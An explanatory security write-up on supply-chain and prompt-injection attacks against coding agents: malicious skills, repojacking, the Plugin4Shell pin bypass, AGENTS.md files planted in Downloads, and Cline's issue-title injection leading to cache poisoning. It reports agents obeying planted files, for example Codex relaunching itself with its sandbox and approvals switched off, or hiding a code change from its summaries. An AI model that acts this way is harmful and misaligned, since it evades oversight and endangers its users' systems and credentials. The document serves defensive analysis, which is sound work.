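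Suppose that in March a security engineer at the ticket company reads every file in a plugin for writing release notes and approves it. By June the developers' agents may be running something else. The author may have released a new version, a stranger may have taken over the author's repository, or a page the plugin sends the agent to may have changed. The approval is still on record, and nothing on the laptops shows that it is out of date.

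Most plugins and skills come from Git repositories, which store each saved state of the files as a commit. Every repository has a default branch, a name that points to a commit and moves forward when the author adds another. Red Hat (2026) points out that a user who reinstalls a Claude Code plugin gets whatever is on the default branch at that moment. A malicious commit to that branch therefore reaches everyone who installs the plugin until the author removes the commit.

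A reviewer also has to decide how far to follow a skill's chain of calls. A skill can invoke a command, which calls a script, which contacts an MCP server. The user approved the installation but not each of these steps.

### A skill that took its instructions from a web page

AIR Security, a start-up that sells protection for AI agents, tested this gap in June 2026 with a skill called brand-landingpage. The skill offered to interview users about their brand and then build them a web page with Stitch, a Google design tool. Hoppe (2026) analysed the skill's main file in *Anatomy of a Malicious AI Skill* and found no malicious line.

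Before the interview, the agent had to get Stitch ready:

1. Read the documentation for Stitch's SDK and treat it as the authority, because the SDK was new and still changing.
2. Install the SDK if it was missing, normally for the whole computer.
3. Check that the user had set up a key for Stitch, without ever displaying it.
4. Make one small test call and try to fix any problem before involving the user.

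The file also included an instruction not to bother the user with installation details. Hoppe remarks that an honest author would write the same guide for a new SDK. The only thing wrong was the documentation address near the end of the file, which contained the product's name but belonged to AIR, not Google.

The attack path then looked like this:

- skill → documentation page → installation instructions → command on the user's computer

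AIR kept the page harmless until the scanners had passed the skill, and then changed it. An agent that followed the new instructions acted with its user's permissions. AIR's version only collected the user's email address, according to The Hacker News (2026), but AIR could have used the same page to make the agent install a program that steals passwords.

Every scanner AIR tried marked the skill as safe, including Cisco's and NVIDIA's (Constantin, 2026, *A fake AI agent skill passed every security scanner*). A scanner that read only the skill's files would have found nothing malicious, and one that followed the link during the review would have found ordinary documentation. ClawHub's later check of whether a skill's contents fit its stated purpose might well have passed it too, because a skill for Stitch has good reason to install Stitch's SDK.

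Other signs of quality were unreliable too. AIR got the skill into an established GitHub collection, where new entries benefit from the collection's existing stars and reputation. AIR also advertised the skill on Instagram.

Parts of this story rest on AIR's word, and Hoppe marks which ones he could verify himself:

| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The skill contains no malicious code and sends the agent to the wrong site | Hoppe read the file |
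| A public collection accepted the skill | Hoppe traced the pull request and its review on GitHub |
| The skill was still available three months later | Hoppe found the file there in September |
| The preparation took less than an hour | AIR's account |
| The scanners AIR tried all passed the skill | AIR's account |
| The skill reached about 26,000 agents, some of them on corporate accounts | AIR's account |

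Most headlines used the figure of 26,000 agents, which is the hardest to interpret. It could count installations, visits to the documentation page or email addresses received, and each would give a different total. The claims have also become stronger over time. The Hacker News wrote in June that the skill "reached" the agents, while AIR Security's *Plugin4Shell*, from September, says the company seized control of them. AIR could presumably have made many of those agents do more than send an email address, but it didn't try.

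The company also sells a defence against this kind of attack. *AI Agent Firewall Startup AIR Security Emerges From Stealth With $50 Million* (Townsend, 2026) describes the product as a firewall that checks skills, plugins and MCP servers for malicious instructions and excessive permissions. This commercial interest is a reason to treat the company's totals with caution, but it doesn't weaken the attack itself, which anyone can follow by reading the file.

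The file Hoppe found in September still pointed to AIR's site. Anyone who installed the skill then was relying on AIR to keep the page harmless and renew the domain. If a domain lapses, someone else can buy it, as researchers did with one of Salesforce's in 2025.

Pinning the skill would not have stopped this attack, because the skill's file never had to change. The linked page was a run-time dependency that no pin covered. A marketplace could block this attack by requiring authors to put all installation instructions inside the skill, where reviewers can read them. This would inconvenience many honest authors, who link to outside documentation because it changes often, which was also AIR's pretext. A less burdensome check would compare each linked site with the official site of the product that the skill names.

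The company that runs the agent can block this attack path without the marketplace's help. If the ticket company allows its agents to install packages only from an approved list, an instruction to install anything else fails, whoever wrote it. Hoppe concludes that developers should write their own skills. That is realistic for a page of instructions, but much less so for a plugin that includes its own programs.

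### Taking over the repositories behind 925 skills

In its next piece of research, which it calls SkillJacking, AIR reports that it took over the repositories behind 925 skills already in use, rather than using a skill of its own. It says this affected 134,000 agents, an average of about 145 per skill, so most of the skills probably had few users. Because one repository can contain dozens of skills, AIR may have taken over far fewer than 925 repositories.

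An attacker can take over a repository by stealing its maintainer's password or by persuading a tired maintainer to hand over the project. The name SkillJacking suggests a third method, repojacking. When a GitHub account owner renames the account, GitHub redirects the old repository addresses to the new ones. If an attacker then registers the old account name and creates a repository with the same name as the original, the redirect stops and the old address leads to the attacker's files. GitHub blocks this for some popular repositories, but small skills may not qualify.

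Whichever method the attacker uses, the marketplace entry keeps the same address, and users still see the reviews and recommendations the previous owner earned. The attacker doesn't have to win anyone's trust or get a new skill past a scanner, so the attack is easier in this respect than AIR's first one, which needed an advertisement.

Pinning does help in this case, because the marketplace records the exact commit that a reviewer read and the agent requests that commit. The new owner can add other commits, but the agent should ignore them. If the new owner's repository doesn't contain the reviewed commit, the installation fails, which is inconvenient but safe.

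A marketplace can also detect a change of owner. GitHub gives each account a number that stays the same when the account's name changes, so a marketplace can store this number with the repository's address and suspend updates if the address later leads to an account with a different number. That would catch repojacking but not a stolen password, because the attacker would then be using the original account. Maintainers have to prevent password theft themselves by securing their logins.

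### Plugin4Shell

In September 2026, AIR published Plugin4Shell, a way to bypass commit pinning. The coding agents Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex, GitHub Copilot and Google's Gemini CLI could install code that differed from the commit a marketplace had pinned, then report that the installation had succeeded.

#### What a pinned commit promises

Git identifies each commit by a hash, a string of 40 characters that it calculates from the files and their history. Changing one letter in one file gives the new commit a different hash, and in practice nobody can make a second commit with the hash of an existing one. A hash therefore always identifies the same contents, unlike a branch name such as "main", which can point to different commits over time.

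This is why marketplaces pin plugins to hashes. A marketplace's entry for a plugin can include the hash of the reviewed commit as well as the plugin's address. Digital Matters' *Plugin4Shell* (2026) reports that GitHub's documentation for Copilot describes a plugin installed this way as immune to branch moves and to force-pushes, which overwrite a branch's history. The promise is that nothing the plugin's author does later can change what users get.

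#### A branch with the name of a commit

To install a pinned plugin, the agents first cloned its repository, which copied it to the user's computer. They then used Git's checkout command to put the pinned commit's files into the plugin's folder.

Git's checkout command accepts either a commit hash or a branch name, and it chooses the branch if a string matches both. Git also permits branch names that look exactly like a 40-character hash. An attacker who controls the plugin's repository can therefore name a branch after the pinned hash and put any code in it. The attacker also makes it the default branch, because cloning sets up only the default branch on the user's computer under its plain name.

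Sakis (2026), in *Plugin4Shell*, sets out the order of events that AIR describes:

1. The attacker submits a harmless plugin, and the marketplace reviews and pins it.
2. The attacker publishes a harmless update, and the marketplace pins the new commit.
3. The attacker creates a branch with the new commit's hash as its name and puts malicious code in it.
4. Agents that update their plugins automatically clone the repository, check out the hash and get the branch.

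The attacker can also start partway through by hijacking a plugin that people already use. The update in the second step presumably prompts agents that already have the plugin to fetch it again.

In this sequence, the agent wrongly treated a successful checkout command as proof that the right files had arrived. The reviewers made no mistake. The pinned commit is still in the repository, and anyone who looks it up by hash on the website finds the clean files.

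After the checkout, the agent should use Git to check which commit is in the plugin's folder, and stop if its hash differs from the pin. Constantin (2026), in *Plugin4Shell*, describes this as a one-line fix. Checking only that the pinned commit exists would not be enough, because it exists even when the agent has installed different code.

#### The difference in Gemini CLI

Gemini CLI fetched the pinned commit directly, without looking up its hash as a branch name. Git recorded the commit under a temporary name, FETCH_HEAD, which Gemini CLI then checked out. If the repository's default branch was also called FETCH_HEAD, Git checked out that branch into the plugin's folder instead of the pinned commit.

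This version is simpler for the attacker because a branch named FETCH_HEAD works whatever commit the marketplace has pinned. In the other three agents, the branch's name has to be the hash of the pinned commit, so the attacker needs a new branch for every new pin.

#### How many users were exposed

AIR's headline figure of millions of affected agents counts the people who use the four products, but the attack requires more than using one of them. AIR notes that GitHub refuses branch names that look like hashes, so an attacker targeting Claude Code, Codex or Copilot needs a plugin hosted somewhere else, such as Bitbucket or a company's own Git server. All three agents allow such hosts, but the number of pinned plugins on those hosts would be a much better measure of exposure than the number of users.

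AIR also says that the attack requires no action by the victim, which is true only if someone has already installed the plugin and the agent updates it automatically. Sakis writes that Claude Code and Codex update plugins by default, but Claude Code's default does not extend to third-party marketplaces, so users of plugins from those marketplaces would normally have had to request the update. They would still have received the malicious code without warning, but "zero-click" describes only some cases.

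Sakis, citing The Register, says nobody knew of a real attack when AIR published the flaw. But the instructions are now public, and an attacker needs little more than a branch name and a trusted repository.

#### Why a marketplace could not close it alone

The marketplace sets the pin, but the agent on the user's computer fetches and installs the files. A vulnerable agent can still install the wrong code even if the marketplace reviewed the right commit and published the right hash.

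AIR concedes that a marketplace can reduce the danger by listing only plugins on hosts that reject branch names resembling hashes, which in effect means GitHub. This restriction would exclude other hosts that the agents officially support, and it would not protect Gemini CLI, because FETCH_HEAD does not look like a hash.

Any marketplace could plausibly prevent this attack, although AIR calls it a flaw that no marketplace can fix. AIR itself reports in the same post that companies using its marketplace and filter were not affected. The attack works only if the attacker controls the repository from which the agent fetches the plugin, so a marketplace could copy each reviewed commit into its own repository and send agents there. It would have to copy only that commit, since copying the author's branches as well would include the malicious one. Hosting thousands of plugins costs money and requires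 their authors' permission, so an open catalogue run by volunteers is unlikely to do it, but a large company could do it for the twenty plugins its developers use.

#### Fixed versions and what the vendors published

AIR found the flaw in May 2026 and told all four vendors in June. Digital Matters compared AIR's account with the vendors' own pages on 27 September:

| Agent | Fixed version | What the vendor has published |
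|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 2.1.179, released on 16 June | Nine release notes, none of which mentions the fix |
| Codex | 0.146.0 | A changelog entry, "Verify Git plugin SHA checkouts" |
| GitHub Copilot | None reported | No changelog entry about checking the commit |
| Gemini CLI | None planned | Google moved consumer users to its successor, Antigravity CLI, in June |

Anthropic confirmed its fix to AIR on 17 June, and AIR verified OpenAI's on 12 August. Google told AIR on 4 August that it would not patch Gemini CLI because it was retiring the product. None of the four had published a security advisory by 18 September, and the flaw had no CVE number. Many companies use programs that look up CVE numbers to learn what to patch, and those programs would not have detected this flaw.

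The silence about the Claude Code fix matters most to careful users. By late September Claude Code had reached version 2.1.278, and anyone who let it update itself had received the fix months earlier. A company that had pinned it to a reviewed version, and read the release notes to decide when to upgrade, would have found notes on scrolling, dropped connections and loading speed, and no reason to hurry. Pinning blocks good updates as well as bad ones, so someone has to watch for security fixes, and the vendor has to mention them.

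GitHub responded that its platform already blocks such branch names. Sakis accepts this but finds it insufficient, because Copilot expressly allows plugins from other hosts and the agent still does not compare the commit with the pin. As a result, GitHub's documentation also overstates what Copilot does for plugins from those hosts.

Only the vendors can properly close this attack path, and two of them have. Copilot's users can restrict plugins to GitHub repositories and switch off automatic updates where the product allows it. Gemini CLI's remaining users should replace it. For every agent, Digital Matters advises controlling who may add plugin sources and knowing which repositories the pins point to.

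If the ticket company runs its own Git server, Sakis suggests taking a minute to try creating a branch whose name is 40 hexadecimal characters. If the server accepts the name, plugins on that server are open to the attack. The company can also test the agent by making a plugin with the word "reviewed" in one file, pinning that commit, and creating a branch that has the commit's hash as its name and "changed" in place of "reviewed". A fixed agent refuses the installation or installs the version with "reviewed". The test is worth repeating after every large update to the agent, because a change to the installer could bring the flaw back.

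### How many published skills are malicious

AIR's three pieces of research show what an attacker could do, and the security company Zenity has since reported actual attacks. In August 2026, it reported that attackers had copied legitimate skills, published the copies and later added code to steal credentials. TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* reports dozens of dangerous variants and millions of installations, with 1.7 million downloads for one family of skills.

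A copied skill works as well as the original, so early users have no reason to complain and scanners have nothing to detect. The attacker waits until enough people have installed the skill before changing it, which again exploits the gap between review and use. The marketplace is well placed to stop this attack because it can compare new submissions with existing skills and review every update as strictly as the first version.

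The figure of 1.7 million downloads overstates the number of victims. Automated jobs inflate such counts, as they do for the MCP SDKs, and attackers can inflate them too, as researchers showed on ClawHub. Anyone who downloaded a copy before the attacker changed it would have received a clean version and would be harmed only by a later update.

Researchers' estimates of the share of published skills that are dangerous range from less than 1 per cent to more than a quarter, mainly because they count different things.

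*Agent Skills in the Wild* (January 2026) counted security flaws. Its researchers collected skills from two marketplaces and ran 31,132 of them through a scanner that combines fixed rules with a language model's judgement. The scanner found at least one flaw in 8,126 skills, or 26.1 per cent. When the researchers validated it, 86.7 per cent of the skills it flagged really were flawed, and it caught 82.5 per cent of the flawed ones. If those rates hold for the whole collection, the true number can be estimated:

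- correctly flagged: 0.867 × 8,126 ≈ 7,045
- all flawed skills: 7,045 ÷ 0.825 ≈ 8,540, or 27.4 per cent

The scanner's false alarms and misses nearly cancel out, so they hardly affect the total. A more important limit is that "flawed" includes careless skills that ask for more access than they need, whose developers may have meant no harm. Only 5.2 per cent of the skills had severe patterns that strongly suggested bad intent.

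*Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild* (February 2026) counted skills only after confirming malicious behaviour. It found 157 among 98,380, or 0.16 per cent. Bitdefender's figure from the same month, about 17 per cent, is about a hundred times higher. It comes from one marketplace, ClawHub, during a wave of attacks in which a few publishers were uploading malicious skills in bulk.

Because so few skills are malicious, even an accurate scanner can produce mostly false warnings. Suppose a scanner catches every malicious skill and wrongly flags only 1 per cent of the harmless ones. Among 100,000 skills, about 160 of which are malicious, it would flag those 160 and about 998 harmless ones. About six in seven warnings would be false, and a marketplace that blocked every flagged skill would mostly block the work of honest authors.

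All these studies also examined each skill at only one point in time. Brand-landingpage would have passed as harmless in any of them before AIR changed its page, as would Zenity's copied skills before their update. The counts are therefore probably too low for attacks that rely on changes made after review. They also date from the beginning of the year, and marketplaces have since added both checks and skills.

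*Malicious Skill Files and the Agent Plugins Supply Chain* (2026) summarises an experiment from August that tested how often malicious skills succeed once an agent has loaded them. Researchers tried 2,826 hostile skill files on two coding agents. Between 95.5 and 96.1 per cent of the attacks worked on Gemini CLI, and between 71.6 and 74.0 per cent on Qwen Code. The results suggest that users of either agent shouldn't count on the model to refuse, but they don't show how common malicious skill files are, because the researchers used files designed to attack.

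The day after that experiment appeared, OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon's cloud division, Vercel and Anysphere (which makes the code editor Cursor) published Agent Plugins 1.0, a common format for plugins. Plugin developers, including attackers, can now write one package for several agents. The change also helps scanner developers, who have one format to learn instead of five.

### A copied name in Cursor's marketplace

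A single actor produced 54.1 per cent of the malicious skills confirmed in *Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild*, about 85 skills, using a template that imitated well-known brands. An add-on that impersonates a brand does not need to change after review, because people may install it for its name even if it is malicious from the first day.

Arghire (2026) reports in *Malicious Claude Code Extension Served in Cursor Supply Chain Attack* that in November 2026 an attacker used the name of Claude Code, a coding agent, to publish a malicious extension in Cursor's marketplace. An extension is an editor's equivalent of a plugin. This one installed a program that gathered information about the developer's computer and tried to open a reverse SSH tunnel.

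SSH is a standard way to log in to another computer and run commands there. A firewall usually blocks outside connections to a developer's laptop but lets the laptop connect to other computers. In a reverse SSH tunnel, the laptop connects to the attacker's server, and the attacker can use that connection to get into the laptop for as long as it stays open.

- copied name → installation → survey of the computer → outgoing tunnel → attacker's access

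The extension runs as its own program, so this attack path doesn't require a language model to read or obey anything. Training a model to resist prompt injection would therefore not help, and neither would a stricter approval mode in the real Claude Code. Pinning would not help either, because it would keep the malicious version in place just as it would a legitimate one.

Cursor, which runs the marketplace, could stop the attack at its first step by reserving the names of well-known products for publishers who prove they own them. A human reviewer could also ask why an extension from an unknown account carries Anthropic's product name. Anthropic can help by linking to the genuine extension from its site and watching marketplaces for imitations, but it can't itself remove them from Cursor's marketplace.

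Companies do not have to wait for either of them. The ticket company can check an extension's publisher account as well as its name before allowing it, since an impostor can copy the name more easily than the account. It could also allow outgoing SSH connections only to the servers its developers use, such as GitHub, because a complete ban would stop many developers from uploading their work. To test both controls, the company can publish a harmless extension under a familiar name in a marketplace of its own, try to install it on a developer's laptop, and then try to open an SSH connection from that laptop to a test server outside the company.

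## Instruction files planted on a developer's disk

An attacker uploaded a malicious Claude Code extension to Cursor's marketplace under Anthropic's own verified account, according to *A backdoored extension and malicious instruction files in AI coding tools* (2026), so it would have passed a check of the publisher's account. Attackers can also do without a marketplace, because coding agents follow the instruction files they find on disk. In October 2026, the security company Forever Security showed that a web page could save such a file where an agent would read it.

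### Where agents look

OpenAI's Codex reads AGENTS.md before it does any work. *AGENTS.md in Downloads* (David, 2026) reports from OpenAI's documentation that Codex looks for a project's root folder and, if it can't find one, checks the folder where the developer started it. A Downloads folder is rarely a project, so a session started there picks up any AGENTS.md in it.

Claude Code also reads instruction files in every folder above the one it starts in. According to KIberblick's *AGENTS.md im Downloads-Ordner kapert Agenten* (2026), it has accepted AGENTS.md where there is no CLAUDE.md since September 2026, and a developer's personal CLAUDE.md does not prevent this. If a developer at the ticket company unpacks a theatre's project inside Downloads and starts Claude Code in the project's folder, the agent can still read an AGENTS.md in Downloads.

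Codex also keeps the contents of AGENTS.md when it summarises a long conversation, so a planted instruction persists, as *Indirect AGENTS.md Injection* (2026) notes. Text from an ordinary web page may be lost in the summary. VS Code adds AGENTS.md to its chat automatically, and Prompt Security used a harmless-looking version of the file to make an agent email internal data to an outsider.

### What trusting a folder covers

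Many agents ask whether the user trusts a folder before they work in it. *AI coding agents fall for malicious instructions planted in the Downloads folder* (Markovic, 2026) reports that Codex follows an AGENTS.md only in a trusted folder, but that Downloads counts as trusted once the user has worked there. If a user started Codex there in spring to rename photographs, that trust would extend to a file that a web page saved there in October. A reviewed plugin has the same gap between check and use, but in this case nobody reviewed any files.

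Adversa AI's *SymJack* reports that in four command-line agents, including Claude Code and Gemini CLI, accepting the prompt also immediately started any MCP servers defined in the folder's own settings, which the prompt did not display.

Some agents then ask for approval of individual actions. Codex often does so in interactive mode, but not in exec mode, which developers use for automation. Backslash Security asked Codex in exec mode to say hello, in a folder whose AGENTS.md file contained an instruction to copy the developer's cloud credentials before every task. Codex followed the instruction without asking for approval.

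### The file on a customer's computer

Forever Security, which sells software that monitors AI agents, published *Markdown Is the New Executable* on 22 October. In it, the researchers Gal Weizman and Omer Samet describe an alert from a customer's computer. An agent was about to install function-color, a known malicious package from npm, the public registry of JavaScript packages, when Forever's software blocked it. The instruction to install it had come from a 13-kilobyte AGENTS.md file in the Downloads folder. The file looked like ordinary engineering guidelines, but near the end it presented the installation as setting up tools for the user's task.

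Nobody knew how the file had got there. The researchers suggest that it came from a web page, since a page can start a download without a click and choose the file's name and contents. Operating systems ask for approval before they run a program from the internet, but not before another program reads a text file. David reports that the news site BleepingComputer tried Forever's demonstration page in several browsers. Chrome, Edge and Firefox saved the file without asking by default, though they showed a notification, while Brave asked first. This is good evidence that a web page can deliver the file, but not that one did so in the customer's case.

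The full path looks like this:

- web page → browser → Downloads folder → agent → settings file → later sessions

The attack still depends on someone starting an agent in Downloads. Weizman told BleepingComputer that people do this to tidy the folder or to work on something they have just downloaded. Forever Security found that about half of its customers run a coding agent there. If each customer is a company, a single employee running an agent there could be enough for the company to count, so the figure shows little about how many developers are exposed. *AGENTS.md in Downloads hijacks Codex and Claude Code* reports that Claude Code alone started more than 1,300 sessions there, but working out what share this represents would require the total number of sessions. Forever also found that about a quarter of agent sessions open a real browser, and there may be nobody watching those sessions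 to notice a download.

### Codex and the new MCP server

The researchers ran the attacker's own file in an isolated virtual machine. The attack had four steps:

1. The user starts Codex in Downloads and gives it any task.
2. Codex reads AGENTS.md and adds an MCP server called "project-tools" to its settings. The entry contains a start command, as for any local MCP server, and this one installs function-color.
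3. Codex's sandbox blocks the network, so Codex starts a second copy of itself with approvals and the sandbox switched off.
4. Later Codex sessions load the same entry and run its command again, whichever project the user opens.

KIberblick quotes Forever as calling the option that disables the protections "a flag the model wrote itself", but David reports that the file told Codex to use it. Both may be true, because the model has to write out any command it follows. The start command also went through launchctl, the macOS program that launches jobs, and according to Forever this kept the installation outside Codex's control. A sandbox gives little protection if the agent inside it can use another program to do the work outside.

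Codex ran the attacker's command in more than 90 per cent of attempts. Markovic attributes this partly to the file's length and mundane tone, since Codex refuses a short request to install the package. Most attempts used a harmless substitute that opens a calculator, and the researchers ran the real package only once, so the percentage measures only how often Codex obeys the file. The file was written for Apple computers, since launchctl exists only on Apple's systems, but the security company Checkmarx found that the campaign behind function-color delivers malware to Windows. The package might therefore have done little on the intended computers, though an attacker could easily name a different one.

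npm has since replaced function-color with a placeholder, which disarms this particular file. The method still works with any other command. Deleting AGENTS.md does not help a user whose agent has already followed it, because the entry stays in the settings.

Settings files suit an attacker who wants lasting access, because the harness acts on them at the start of a session and the attacker doesn't have to trick the model again. Windsurf's agent could also write to its own MCP configuration. Attackers can also hide in hooks, which stay on disk after the developer removes the package that wrote them.

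### Claude Code and the false gateway

To test Claude Code, the researchers wrote their own CLAUDE.md, modelled on the attacker's file. Nobody has found this version on a customer's computer. It contains an instruction to change the address where the agent sends model requests, with the new address described as the company's internal gateway. Some companies do route their traffic through such a gateway, so the instruction is not obviously strange.

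Once Claude Code had saved the change in the project's settings, it sent its requests and the user's login token to the researchers' server. The researchers then used the token on Anthropic's real service and took over the user's account without any malicious code.

The server can also answer in the model's place. In the next session it can send back tool calls, such as shell commands with the sandbox turned off, and the harness treats them as the model's decisions. Better training against prompt injection would not help, because the real model is no longer involved. The provider normally decides which model an agent uses, but here anyone who can edit one line in a settings file can replace the model.

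| | Codex | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Who wrote the file | An attacker | The researchers |
| Setting changed | A new MCP server, for the whole computer | The model's address, for one project |
| First gain for the attacker | Commands on the computer | The login token |
| Success | More than 90 per cent | About half for the new address, about a fifth for commands in the same session |
| What the victim has to undo | The MCP entry and anything it installed | The address, and the token as well |

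Sources differ on what the second agent did in about half of the tests. Markovic and KIberblick report that it made the settings change, while *AGENTS.md in Downloads hijacks Codex and Claude Code* reports that it ran commands. Both accounts could describe the same runs, because the server can send commands once the new address is in use.

It is also unclear what stopped the other half. Claude Code normally asks a person to approve such a change, and the model often refuses to make it. KIberblick credits the approval prompt. If the model refused, the result will change with the next model, but if a person refused, the result depends on how carefully that person reads the prompt. Few participants in Anthropic's approval test refused a clearly dangerous command.

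KIberblick gives neither the number of runs nor the model versions, and warns that nobody has independently checked the figures. The number of runs matters because five successes in ten, for example, would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 19 to 81 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. The results also don't rank the two agents fairly, because the researchers gave each agent different files with different instructions.

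### Whether the vendors have anything to fix

Forever Security argues that OpenAI and Anthropic have nothing to patch, because an agent that follows the AGENTS.md in its folder is working as intended, just as a browser is when it displays a phishing page. *A backdoored extension and malicious instruction files in AI coding tools* reports that neither company had publicly responded by 2 November, and the coverage mentions no change to either product. Both companies already advise developers to start agents in a project's directory. This does not fully protect Claude Code users, because the project itself may be inside Downloads.

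There is a reasonable case for treating the user's decision to trust a folder as the security boundary. A model can't reliably distinguish a team's own rules from a stranger's by reading them, and the user usually knows which folders belong to the team. OpenAI also considered a related attack from NVIDIA's AI Red Team, in which a malicious package detects that it is running under Codex and writes an AGENTS.md file. According to daily.dev, the file contained instructions for Codex to add a five-minute delay to programs and leave the change out of its summaries. OpenAI concluded that the risk was not significantly greater than the risk from any compromised dependency.

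That answer is mostly right for NVIDIA's attack, since a package that can write the file can already run code and could alter the programs itself. It doesn't apply to a file planted in Downloads, because a web page can run commands on a developer's laptop only if the agent follows the file's instructions.

The user's decision is also a poor boundary here because the user has little idea what it covers. Someone who trusts Downloads is probably thinking of the documents they saved there, and not of instructions that may arrive later. The vendors could improve this without changing the purpose of AGENTS.md:

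- The agent could ask again whenever an instruction file is new or has changed, as direnv does for its settings. This would annoy teams that edit the file often.
- It could ignore instruction files that carry the mark which browsers on Windows and macOS attach to downloads. Some programs drop the mark when they copy or unpack a file, so this would catch only the simplest route.
- Ordinary code could stop the agent from editing its own settings without approval. Cursor's developers already did this for its MCP configuration.

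The last change would be the most useful, because it would also protect against instructions that arrive by other routes. As Forever argues, vendors can't patch their tools to stop the file from being read, but both attacks did their lasting damage through a settings change. Even the comparison with browsers supports some action, since browser makers warn users about known phishing pages.

### Adding the disk to the diagram

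A data flow diagram that shows only network inputs and packages does not cover this attack. An analyst would include the web pages that the agent fetches, but would probably leave out a page that the developer opens in a browser. The analyst can find such entry points by listing every place on disk from which the agent takes instructions or settings, and then everything that can write there.

| Place | What can write there |
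|---|---|
| The project's folder | Merged pull requests, installed packages, the agent |
| Folders above it | Any program that runs as the developer |
| Downloads | The same programs, and web pages in browsers that save without asking |
| Unpacked archives and shared drives | Whoever prepared or can change the files |
| The agent's settings | The agent, and any program that runs as the developer |

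Code review covers only the pull requests in the first row. It misses a file in Downloads, which never passes through the repository. The ticket company's attack tree already had a branch for adding a line to CLAUDE.md, and a team that reviews every repository change might mistakenly mark that branch as closed.

Attackers and researchers have used other planted files too. Google Cloud describes a malicious settings file in a folder named "coding-challenge", which an editor reads when someone opens the folder. Security scanners missed the file for several days. Another attack, from the security company Manifold Security, works only if the hostile repository arrives as a folder with its hidden Git data already inside, for example in a zip archive or on a USB stick. Cloning the repository doesn't trigger the attack, according to Expert Insights' *Hackers can get Claude Code, Cursor and other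 AI agents to hack*. A company that checks only the repositories its developers clone would therefore miss this attack.

The settings file needs two arrows on the diagram, one from the agent that writes it and one to every later session that loads it. Without the second arrow, the attack seems to end when the developer closes the agent.

The ticket company can use its start script to block agents from running in Downloads, its subfolders, or the home folder. It can also set browsers to prompt before saving, and make the agents' settings read-only for the account that runs them. Keeping the publishing token off the laptops still protects the ticket-checking package, but not the source code or the model login. If a developer finds a planted file, the team should look for unfamiliar MCP servers and a changed model address, remove them, and replace the agent's tokens.

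To test these controls, the company can put up an internal web page that saves a harmless AGENTS.md containing an instruction to add an MCP server whose command creates an empty file. A tester opens the page in each permitted browser, starts each agent in Downloads with an ordinary task, then starts it again in another project and looks for the empty file. One clean run proves little, because an attack may work only some of the time. If it works one time in five, the tester needs fourteen independent runs to bring the chance of missing it below 5 per cent.

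## From a GitHub issue title to a published package at Cline

Companies that take publishing tokens off developers' laptops usually move them into the CI pipeline, where an attacker can still try to reach them. Cline, an open-source coding agent with about five million installs, kept its publishing tokens there. In February 2026 an outsider, who had probably obtained one of the tokens by opening a GitHub issue, used it to publish an unauthorised version of Cline's command-line program.

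The security researcher Adnan Khan had found this path in December 2025, and he published it on 9 February in *Clinejection* (2026):

- issue title → triage agent → build cache → nightly release job → publishing token → npm

### The triage job

On 21 December 2025, Cline's maintainers added a job that answered new issues automatically. It used Claude Code Action, Anthropic's package for running Claude Code in GitHub Actions, which is GitHub's CI service. When someone opened an issue, GitHub started a temporary computer called a runner, where Claude read the issue and responded.

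The action normally checks that whoever triggers it has write access to the repository. Cline turned this check off for everyone because the job was meant to answer strangers. Sharma (2026) notes in *hackerbot-claw* that Anthropic's documentation calls that setting "a significant security risk". Cline also gave Claude a shell and tools for editing files and fetching web pages.

The job copied the issue's title into Claude's prompt. Khan wrote a title that looked like a tool's error message, with an instruction to install a helper package before continuing. The package's address looked trustworthy because it named Cline's own repository, but the code was in a fork, another user's copy. GitHub lets people reach a fork's commits through the original repository's address. npm runs a package's installation script automatically, so Claude had no chance to read it first. Khan tested this on a copy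 of the repository with his own model key, and Claude Opus 4.5 followed the instruction every time.

An attacker who got this far controlled the runner but had little to steal. The job's GitHub token could read the code, which was already public, and write to issues. The only other secret was the key for Anthropic's model. A reviewer who looked at this job alone might have rated the exposure as minor.

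### How a read-only job reached the release

Each build of a JavaScript project may need hundreds of packages. To save time, a job can store the downloaded packages in GitHub's cache under a name called a key, and later jobs can restore them. Jobs that run on a repository's default branch share one cache. Cline's triage job and its nightly release job both ran there, so either could write entries that the other would read. Willison (2026) writes that both jobs used the same key, but Khan's account shows that the attack did not need a shared key, because code on a runner can write to the cache under any key, even if the job's own steps never use caching.

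The read-only permission did not prevent this because it applies to a different token, the one that controls what a job can do to the repository through GitHub's API. SafeDep's *Cache Poisoning Through pull_request_target* explains that GitHub gave each job separate access to the cache, which the permission settings did not cover.

The release job's key consisted of the operating system's name and a hash of the file that lists the exact version of every package. That file is public, so an attacker can work out the key. According to a comment in Cline's workflow, the job would reuse the folder only if the list matched exactly. But the hash covers only the list, so a matching key doesn't show that the folder contains the listed packages.

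Nobody can overwrite an existing cache entry, and the triage job had no permission to delete one. However, GitHub limits each repository's cache to 10 gigabytes by default and evicts the least recently used entries when the cache exceeds that limit. An attacker could therefore fill the cache with junk until GitHub removed the real entry, then save a poisoned one under the same key.

Until November 2025 this was slow, because GitHub enforced the limit about once a day. In *Turning Almost Nothing into a Supply Chain Compromise of Angular* (2026), Khan explains that on 20 November GitHub began evicting entries immediately. An attacker could then evict an entry and replace it within a single run. Cline added its triage job a month later.

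The nightly release started at about 2 a.m. UTC and restored the packages from the cache. A poisoned entry could also replace the clean-up code that the standard step for copying the repository onto the runner runs at the end of a job. The attacker's code would then run in a job that held the tokens for npm and two editor-extension marketplaces.

Those tokens could also publish production releases. The two marketplaces issue tokens for a publisher's whole account, and Cline used the same account for its nightly and production extensions. An npm token can be limited to a single package, but Cline published both versions of its command-line program as the same package.

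Khan had already described cache poisoning on GitHub in *The Monsters in Your Build Cache* (2024). At the time, many developers thought it was safe to run a stranger's code in a job with a read-only token and no secrets, as Khan had previously thought.

### The path as an attack tree

The tree below marks six places where somebody could have cut the path.

- Publish an unauthorised version of Cline (all of these)
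  - Run code in the nightly release job (all of these)
    - Run code in a job that can write to the shared cache (any one of these)
      - Get the triage agent to run a command (cuts 1 and 2)
      - Exploit another job that runs outsiders' code
    - Save a poisoned entry under the release job's key (cut 3)
    - Have the release job restore the entry (cut 4)
  - Copy a token that can publish production versions (cut 5)
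  - Use the token before Cline revokes it (cut 6)

| Cut | Change that breaks the path | Who controlled it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Let only people with write access start the agent | Cline's maintainers |
| 2 | Give the agent no shell and no tools for changing files | Cline's maintainers |
| 3 | Refuse cache writes from jobs that outsiders can start | GitHub |
| 4 | Build releases without the cache | Cline's maintainers |
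| 5 | Publish nightly versions under a separate name, with a separate token | Cline's maintainers, within the token rules of npm and the marketplaces |
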